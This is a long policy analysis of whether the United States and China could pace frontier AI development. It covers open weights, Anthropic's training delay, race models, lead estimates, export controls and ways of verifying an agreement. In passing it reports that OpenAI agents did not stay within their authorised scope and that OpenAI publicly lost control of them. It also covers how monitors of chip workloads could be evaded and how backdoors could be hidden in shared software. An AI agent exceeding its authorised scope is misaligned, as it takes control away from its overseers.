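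Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models (the numbers that make a trained model work), so anyone can download and run them. This has made the models popular around the world, including in the United States, though it brings in little money. Publishing weights fits badly with the standards that Western developers have written. A company can withdraw a model it sells access to when a danger appears, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Publication would also weaken a waiting period, because a Chinese developer could keep its own researchers from using a new model for 90 days while everyone else, including its competitors, used the published copy to build the next one. A shared standard would need a rule about publication, and that rule would take away Chinese companies' main way of winning users.

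American limits could also miss these companies. According to Lawfare, several bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, to spare small laboratories. Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a model that its developer gives away.

The other big difference is state direction. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. If the government can ask companies short of chips to go without good ones, it could presumably ask them to wait before using a new model. But the companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which were designed for games and fall just below the limits in American export rules, and they rent the best chips in data centres abroad. Companies used to working just below a limit might do the same with a capability threshold.

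The most prominent Chinese responses to American appeals to pace AI development have come from the government and the state press, which called the appeals fearmongering and a bid for profit. Chinese companies have little reason to contradict them in public, and the government's decision on pacing will matter more than theirs. The Chinese industry's commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed, require testing but don't limit the speed of development.

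### Safety or self-interest

Critics in the United States share Beijing's suspicion that the companies want standards for their own benefit. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance, and they did. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow let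 the incumbents "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase.

The charge is stronger against some parts of Amodei's plan than others. An antitrust waiver would help incumbents most, because it would let the leaders discuss their timetables with each other. Audits also favour large companies, since their cost falls more heavily on small ones. The revenue thresholds are meant to prevent that, though startups doubt that they do. The speed limit would mainly hurt the leaders. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code it merges into its systems, so a rule that keeps the newest model out of research would slow Anthropic more than a startup with no frontier model. A company that wanted legislation for its own protection would ask for it to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from liability, and Amodei opposes both.

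Stock offerings are a second possible motive for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for listings in the summer, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and Bergmayer suggests that companies sometimes act cautiously before an offering when they are unsure of the markets' support. Anthropic listed in November, and after an unsteady first week its shares rose 5 per cent on the day it disclosed the training delay. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. If they continue to tolerate delays, companies will be less exposed and can more easily remain cautious.

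Acts that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than its motives. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards, and suspended work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Each decision gave competitors time. But OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its agents, and another such accident could have harmed it far more than postponing a product, so self-interest could explain both decisions.

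Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted it. But the delay is cheaper than it looks, since the company had new models to sell while it waited. Amodei has promised to extend it if progress on security and alignment does not satisfy him by January. An extension would cost Anthropic much more than the first six weeks if Google kept releasing models at its autumn pace.

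## Whether a lead over the rival makes agreement easier or harder

How long Anthropic can keep extending its training delay depends partly on China, because Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. In a passage of his September essay that Qian quotes, he wrote that if they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He concluded that democracies should make their lead as large as possible.

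On this view, a lead gives the leading country time to work on safety, so the United States should find it easier to accept a slowdown the further ahead it is. But efforts to widen the lead could make China less willing to agree, and Americans may never feel that their lead is large enough.

### A race in which the leader can afford to be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a simple mathematical model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended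 rather than causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, and its chance of success is then about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its precautions and overtake if

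s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D / e.

The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level of D / e, or 1 if D / e is greater than 1. With a lead D of 0.2 and an enmity e of 0.8, that level is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.1 it could expect from the leader's victory. The leader can choose 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to do this if its lead doubles to 0.4 or enmity halves to 0.4.

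Amodei's rule matches the case where enmity is 1, because the leader can then spend exactly its lead on safety. When enmity is lower, the leader can spend more than its lead, because the follower could overtake but does not think the extra risk is worth taking.

By the same formula, widening a lead does not always leave more room for safety precautions. If export controls increased the American lead by a fifth and also increased enmity by a fifth, the leader would have no more room for precautions than before. Enmity cannot rise above 1 in the model, so a large enough gain in the lead always helps. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams might hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to the other winning, a case the model excludes.

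In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster can be more likely when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is about 38 per cent if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and about 59 per cent if both know both capabilities. The risk rises because a team that knows it is close behind can gain by cutting corners on safety. Published rankings of American and Chinese models might therefore make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

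The model leaves out much of what matters between the United States and China. In the model, teams cannot check each other's precautions, and they race only once, so no team can retaliate later or earn a reputation for keeping its word. The leader's actions also do not affect the size of its lead. This last assumption matters most for Amodei's claim, because Chinese developers learn from American AI models, and an American slowdown would leave them with less to learn from.

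### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 starts from this finding and puts China six to seven months behind. In the writer's own view the gap is about two months longer, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

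Other estimates of the lead in months are similar. In June, David Sacks put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models that anyone can download matched American models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

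Estimates in percentages vary much more. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, cites a Stanford report in which the gap on Arena, a popular leaderboard, shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That index had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Politicians on either side can therefore choose a ranking that suits them.

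ChinaTalk relies on a different kind of estimate, which the Institute for Progress based on computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation of American models. Its evidence for this is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model.

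Followers gain in other ways too, according to the article. A company that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for a fraction of the price and use efficiency techniques that others have already shown to work. The article calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides behind the leader to escape the wind, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Imitation can also be fast without any distillation. According to Epoch AI, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch doubts that such borrowing is enough for a company with little computing power to close the gap.

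### What would happen if the United States slowed down

A backward-looking gap can mislead anyone deciding whether to slow down. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the follower's chips and talent and on what it can still copy. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should estimate the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training data and espionage.

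A rough calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose China's own resources would leave it 13 months behind, copying halves any gap, and China keeps working at full speed while the United States gives up some months of progress.

| Progress the US gives up | Lead if Chinese progress does not depend on the US | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if the US first stops all copying |
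|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 13 months | China leads by 6.5 months | None | None |

Amodei's rule corresponds to the second column, where the United States can slow down only by as much as its visible lead. If copying matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, the United States could slow down by about twice that before China caught up. Stopping distillation would double the lead at each point but would not let the United States slow down any more in total. Only a change in what China can do by itself, such as how many chips it has, would do that. The weakest assumption is that copying always closes half the gap, since nobody has observed a long American slowdown.

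A ChinaTalk article considers two more realistic scenarios. In one, the government limits what companies put into development, for example by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold computing advantage, or four doublings, amounts to a 13-month lead, so halving American research computing would shorten the lead by a little over three months. The article predicts that such a limit would use up only part of the lead.

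This estimate is based on a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems do most of it, adding chips is like adding researchers, and a developer that gives up chips could lose much more. A restriction on automated research would also be hard to enforce without someone inside the company who can see how it uses its chips.

In the other scenario, developers keep building but wait longer before releasing each model. If learning from released American models saves China six months, and American companies hold their models back for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The author expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen.

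This would give testers more time, but companies could keep improving their internal models, as they could under Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public. The ChinaTalk article acknowledges that this is not pacing. A model kept unreleased in a laboratory for six months is also a good target for spies.

American companies have since made distillation harder, which would weaken the effect of a release delay on China. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. But a model that writes software for a customer has to show the code and most of the steps it takes, and a Chinese developer can check the code by running it. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating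 AI research. In one campaign Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax collected about 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's main advantage over China is its computing power, which he puts at nine to one, rather than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The United States could therefore let its lead shrink, match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips, and use the rest for safety, security and running AI systems across the economy.

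Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow a developer down. OpenAI lost weeks to months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A developer that moved more steadily might have got just as far. He adds that a lead offers no protection if a foreign state can steal the model, and that American developers are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so.

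One objection he considers is that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies go on competing. At nine to one, four American companies with equal shares would each still have more than twice China's total. But estimates of the ratio vary widely because they count different things. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American chip policy published in December 2026, puts it at about six to one for all the computing power available in the two countries. Split four ways, that would leave each American company with only one and a half times as much as a pooled Chinese project.

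### A lead that never feels large enough

Even if the United States has room to slow down, its leaders have to believe that it does. Qian thinks they will not, because people in Washington judge the race by much more than the quality of the best models. She calls their arguments the "but China" bundle and examines them one at a time.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, which people often cite as a reason it will win. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and China lacks the advanced chips to use the surplus for AI. China also has many engineers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. Pay at Chinese developers is about an eighth of the American level. China's large supply of personal data matters less than people assume because developers now make more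 of their gains in the later stages of training, which need specialised data that China's industry is only beginning to produce.

Qian thinks none of these would change much during a slowdown. She attributes the fear to people mistaking official ambitions for achievements and a few striking cases for the whole industry. Her argument also shows a contradiction in the policy of getting ahead first. Washington hopes to widen the gap partly by pushing American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to restrain.

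Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, so Qian's claim that nobody has a number in mind isn't quite true. But even the bottom of that range is nearly twice the present lead. According to Epoch, the gap has been as wide as 14 months since 2023, and the United States did not slow down then. That is weak evidence of what it would do with a similar lead now, because models were less capable.

People who want wider controls answer that a small lead is worse than a larger one, even if the larger one is insufficient. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be completely rational for both to keep pushing. In the race model, too, the leader's safety level falls to zero when there is no lead. The lead may also be getting harder to keep. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in gains from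 every generation of American models they distil, just as AI is about to speed up AI research. MiniMax says one of its models has already helped with its own training.

Some would go further and cut off the machines that make chips. Saif Khan, who worked on export controls under Biden and in Trump's second term, told ChinaTalk about his think tank's projections for deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. If the United States and its allies stopped exporting them now, the think tank projects, China might make about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That could prolong the American lead for years. It would help little with a pacing decision in 2027, though Khan doubts that all the important decisions will come that soon.

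*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) finds that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, which Wessner thinks also requires sustained investment in innovation at home. Wider controls could therefore give the United States a longer lead without answering Qian's objection, because people who fear a Chinese breakthrough in chips would fear the next one just as much.

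### What Washington and Beijing are doing

The Trump administration's stated aim is to stay ahead. Its AI plan is called "Winning the Race" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). When Trump rejected the slowdown in September, he said that the United States was ahead and stressed the importance of staying there (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His government has been more active against distillation and, since November, against rented computing power.

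American AI companies were the first to make the accusation of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google published similar findings. All three treat this as a breach of their terms of service, and so of contract, as Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee. By April the White House had described "industrial-scale campaigns", according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In July Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft.

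Distillation is legal, and companies everywhere use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to bring AI into factories, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing definite. Agreeing on a line between ordinary distillation and theft would be a fairly modest goal for negotiators, but China would have to give up part of what keeps it close behind the Americans in AI.

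How much the chip rule of 16 November will widen the lead depends on whether officials enforce it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. These figures are uncertain, since ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* had put the rented share at two-fifths days earlier. On the later estimate, each additional tenth of the rented computing that the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the rule would have to stop roughly half to produce the six months in the title. Those six months measure the lead in computing power, and the gain in model quality would probably be smaller.

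The rule has two large gaps. It does not apply inside the United States, so a Chinese company could move from a data centre in Malaysia to one in Virginia. It also exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos people see. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one technology company, probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, most of that business might escape the rule. Trump may also not be committed to the rule. Julian Gewirtz thought the president seemed largely unaware of it on the day it came out.

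Chinese companies are nevertheless taking the rule seriously. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its models would slow, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Large companies have chip stockpiles and other income, but DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai must keep releasing new models to raise money. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the rule and the new defences against distillation could together widen the gap to nine months.

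The Chinese government publicly aims to catch up without American chips, so it has kept companies from buying the H200. It has not proposed to slow AI development, and the state press has rejected the American company Anthropic's call to do so. China Daily called the proposal a response to Chinese competition and compared it to a club that wrote its membership rules before it announced the guest list, according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* in Tom's Hardware. The newspaper also cited the success of Chinese models as proof that American restrictions had failed.

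The same article still supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and mentioned the planned AI dialogue as a place to start. Beijing has rejected a slowdown designed by Americans, but it is unclear how it would respond to one it had helped write.

### Whether export controls are worth trading

Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares two paths for American policy. On the transactional path, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. On the strict path, his administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The results for 2030 depend on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

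| American computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional path | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict path | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The ratios are easier to judge in months. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lead. In 2027, strict enforcement would put the United States about two and a half months further ahead than the transactional path. By 2030 the difference would be nearly six months if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but still about two and a half if it grew quickly. This conversion is rough, because the two studies count computing power differently and the relation between chips and progress may change, but it suggests that controls would gain about as much time as a few delays like Anthropic's would take.

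Loosening chip controls could still be a useful offer to China. It would be most useful to an American negotiator if Chinese factories struggle, because Beijing would then need foreign chips most. If Chinese production grows quickly, the strict path's advantage in computing power falls from twelvefold in 2027 to fivefold in 2030, and the United States would have less to offer each year. Anyone who wants to exchange chips for limits on development therefore has a reason to try soon.

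Amodei does not propose such an exchange. In November he described his plan as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Rhodium Group, people who share his view argue that if automated AI research is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down at the same time, and that controls are how to slow China. But Beijing would gain nothing by agreeing if the controls stayed in place either way, just as it would gain nothing if Washington threatened to throttle China and could not withdraw the threat. Controls might make it easier for the United States to slow down but harder for both countries to slow down together.

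The events of November give some evidence that controls need not prevent talks. Beijing threatened countermeasures and has strong ones available. Its truce on rare earths ends on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, and its suspension of limits on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers also need, ends in November 2027. Xi still went on to discuss AI with Trump in Shenzhen, though neither government was proposing to slow anything down.

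Xi may also mind the rule less than the companies do, since it pushes them towards the Chinese chips he wants them to buy. If so, controls would be less of an obstacle to an agreement, but also less of an incentive for China to make one. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of its two paths, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep changing. The United States would then antagonise Beijing without gaining much time, and would have no consistent policy it could offer to change.

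## Whether compliance can be checked and safety knowledge shared safely

If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to slow AI development, each would want to check that the other's laboratories had slowed down. Checking would mean inspecting data centres that both governments treat as strategic assets. Sharing safety research is also risky, because research that makes a rival's models safer may also make them more capable. The more serious these two problems are, the less talks can achieve before either side trusts the other.

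### Why inspection can defeat itself

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them money and preserve the balance of power. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspections can also make that state easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore allow enough inspection to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state is no longer safe, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

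In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Without inspections, when τ depends on spies and satellites alone, an agreement can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

δ is the weight a state gives the next period compared with this one. S is what the two states together gain from the agreement compared with its collapse, and G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

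Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If the weapons are worth 50 to the cheater, the agreement holds when the other side detects at least a third of the attempts. If they are worth 100, it must detect about nine in ten, and if they are worth more than 110, even perfect detection is not enough. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power puts this value, G, very high, so it needs nearly perfect monitoring.

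Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting state's chances in a conflict. That state then gains more by breaking the agreement, so it wants a larger share of the benefits in return for staying in, which leaves less to reward the other state for complying.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without permission.

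The largest AI data centres are a little like those warships, since satellites can see them. But AI is harder to inspect than older weapons in one respect, because an inspector with enough access to a trained model might copy it, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count warheads.

A lack of political will can block an agreement before verification does. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that two sides must be open to a deal in principle before it matters how they would enforce it. Neither Washington nor Beijing is proposing to slow AI development, so that condition is not met for an agreement on pacing. This could change quickly. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.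 Verification methods that take years to develop would have to be ready before such an opportunity arose.

### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, separates declared uses of computing power from undeclared ones. For declared uses, an inspector has to confirm that a model came from the training its developer describes and that its test results are genuine. For undeclared uses, the inspector has to account for everything that known data centres do and make sure that no hidden ones exist.

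States could check compliance in six ways. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Each method could work alone if states developed it fully, and together they would catch violations that any one of them missed. The methods that use people are available soonest, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, while a determined state could still get around the equipment.

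| What to check | How | What the check could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Sales records, registers, satellite pictures, visits | A country's total computing power, and where to attack it | Works now for large sites |
| What the chips are doing | Power sensors, cable taps, chip security features, rerunning samples of the work | Security systems and, with cable taps, perhaps code and data | Early experiments |
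| Training runs | Inspectors on site, code and data reviews, copies of the model during training | Training methods and the model itself | Possible now only with intrusive access |
| Tests before release | A second team repeats the test on the same model | The model's weaknesses and dangerous test questions | Allied testers already do it |
| Release decisions | Published reports, interviews, whistleblowers | Unreleased products and business plans | Works now for public releases, poorly for internal use |

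### Finding the chips

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a halt that could last decades, which is far more than pacing. Their draft is still useful to people with milder aims because it sets out what a checkable agreement would require.

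Under the draft, the United States, China and the other members would register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would finish the first register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

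New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. China's growing chip industry is the main complication.

Chips that already exist are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips is the first check to fail as dangerous AI needs less computing power. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

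Better algorithms make the search harder. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and fewer than 400 in three. They think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which inspectors would check partly by interviewing the researchers. A government that found chip inspections intrusive would find these checks much more so.

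A register would also be awkward for Beijing, which would have to list any smuggled American chips and so show Washington where its export controls had failed. The million or more gaming cards that Chinese AI companies have bought might not appear, since Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. A list of every important data centre would be very useful to a state considering the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

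### Watching what the chips do

Finding a data centre does not show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, released in 2024, took about three times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The developer would submit its training code in advance, let officials examine its data under supervision, and supply copies of the model on request. Inspectors could not take any storage devices away.

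These rules would probably catch most cheating at a declared site, but they would also give a foreign government a detailed view of how a rival builds AI. Scher and his colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. For military and intelligence sites, they suggest more automated checks and less access for foreigners. That would reassure the armed forces, but a rival would most expect to find a secret project at those sites.

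Engineers are therefore looking for checks that reveal less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and had software flag anything that looked different. The method caught nearly all the forbidden training, including training he had disguised in several ways. Because the sensor measures only current, it reveals far less than a code inspection would.

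The monitor still needs the operator's help at the start, because the inspector has to record what permitted work looks like on the operator's own hardware. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training. Kimpson also used a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to avoid detection.

The two countries may also distrust each other's measuring devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the case where rivals have no processor that both trust. It places the check at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors do not have to attach equipment to every chip. In their survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider how to check well-resourced states that try hard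 to cheat. They expect imperfect methods to work well enough in combination, but warn that training spread over many places could make checking much harder.

None of the new technology is mature. By the Institute for Progress's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world are working on it. The institute describes one proposal in which a trusted AI system would inspect a rival's secrets, answer a single question, such as whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. That would nearly remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but both sides would first have to trust the same AI system.

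The institute thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. It proposes that a consortium of government and industry build test sites and eventually a data centre that outsiders can check completely. Teams would also compete for prizes. Each would run a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements with the others, and could win by cheating undetected or by proving that a competitor had cheated. The institute also wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, work that could begin before either country had accepted a limit.

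The same report recommends that American intelligence agencies spy on the executives, lead researchers and computer systems of Chinese laboratories. The two recommendations are compatible from an American point of view, since agencies would need good intelligence to catch violations. But a Chinese official who read both would have good reason to wonder whether American inspectors were also there to spy.

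### Whether embedded evaluators could reassure Beijing

METR's evaluators at Anthropic are the closest thing to a working inspection inside a frontier developer. They see internal systems that satellites and power sensors could not detect. The trade-off between openness and security is mild in this case because Anthropic agreed to the arrangement, both organisations are subject to American courts, and the terms do not give the evaluators access to the models' design.

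Placing a Chinese evaluator in the same office would fully restore the trade-off. Given the disputes over distillation and chips, neither Anthropic nor the US government would readily give a Chinese institute the same access, so the Chinese government would have to rely on what METR published.

METR could probably check whether Anthropic had kept its promise to hold a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Evaluators like METR help to check declared uses and may help to account for a known site, in Baker and colleagues' terms, but they cannot rule out hidden sites.

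METR may object in public if Anthropic hides too much, so foreign readers would at least learn of a dispute. But they could not rule out that the American government had pressured METR to stay silent. A second American evaluator would not help much, since the government could pressure both.

Reports from each side's own evaluators would be more useful if evaluators in both countries asked the same questions and published their methods. A visiting team could then repeat some of the work on a model already on the market. For the most sensitive decisions, the two governments could adopt MIRI's rule that an American and a Chinese inspector must both sign. China has no counterpart to METR yet, because its research institutes have no right to the kind of access METR has. For now, Beijing would probably find the arrangement more useful as a pattern to copy than as evidence about American companies.

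### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask how risky it is to do safety research with a rival. They consider four risks:

- The research could make the most capable AI models in the world even more capable.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid.
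- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas of research where experts have proposed cooperation or have already begun it.

| Area | Stronger AI everywhere | Advantage for the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of verifying claims about AI | Unlikely, with some exceptions | Small if both sides already know the facts they verify | Details of chips and of security at data centres | Backdoors that let a cheater appear honest |
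| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of incidents | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable with a careful choice of topics | Little, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computing and software | Possible, but probably small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, tampering |
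| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Real, if partners share ways to bring out a model's full ability | Depends on the subject: high for cyberattack, low for bias | Greater in joint tests, which need access to models and systems |

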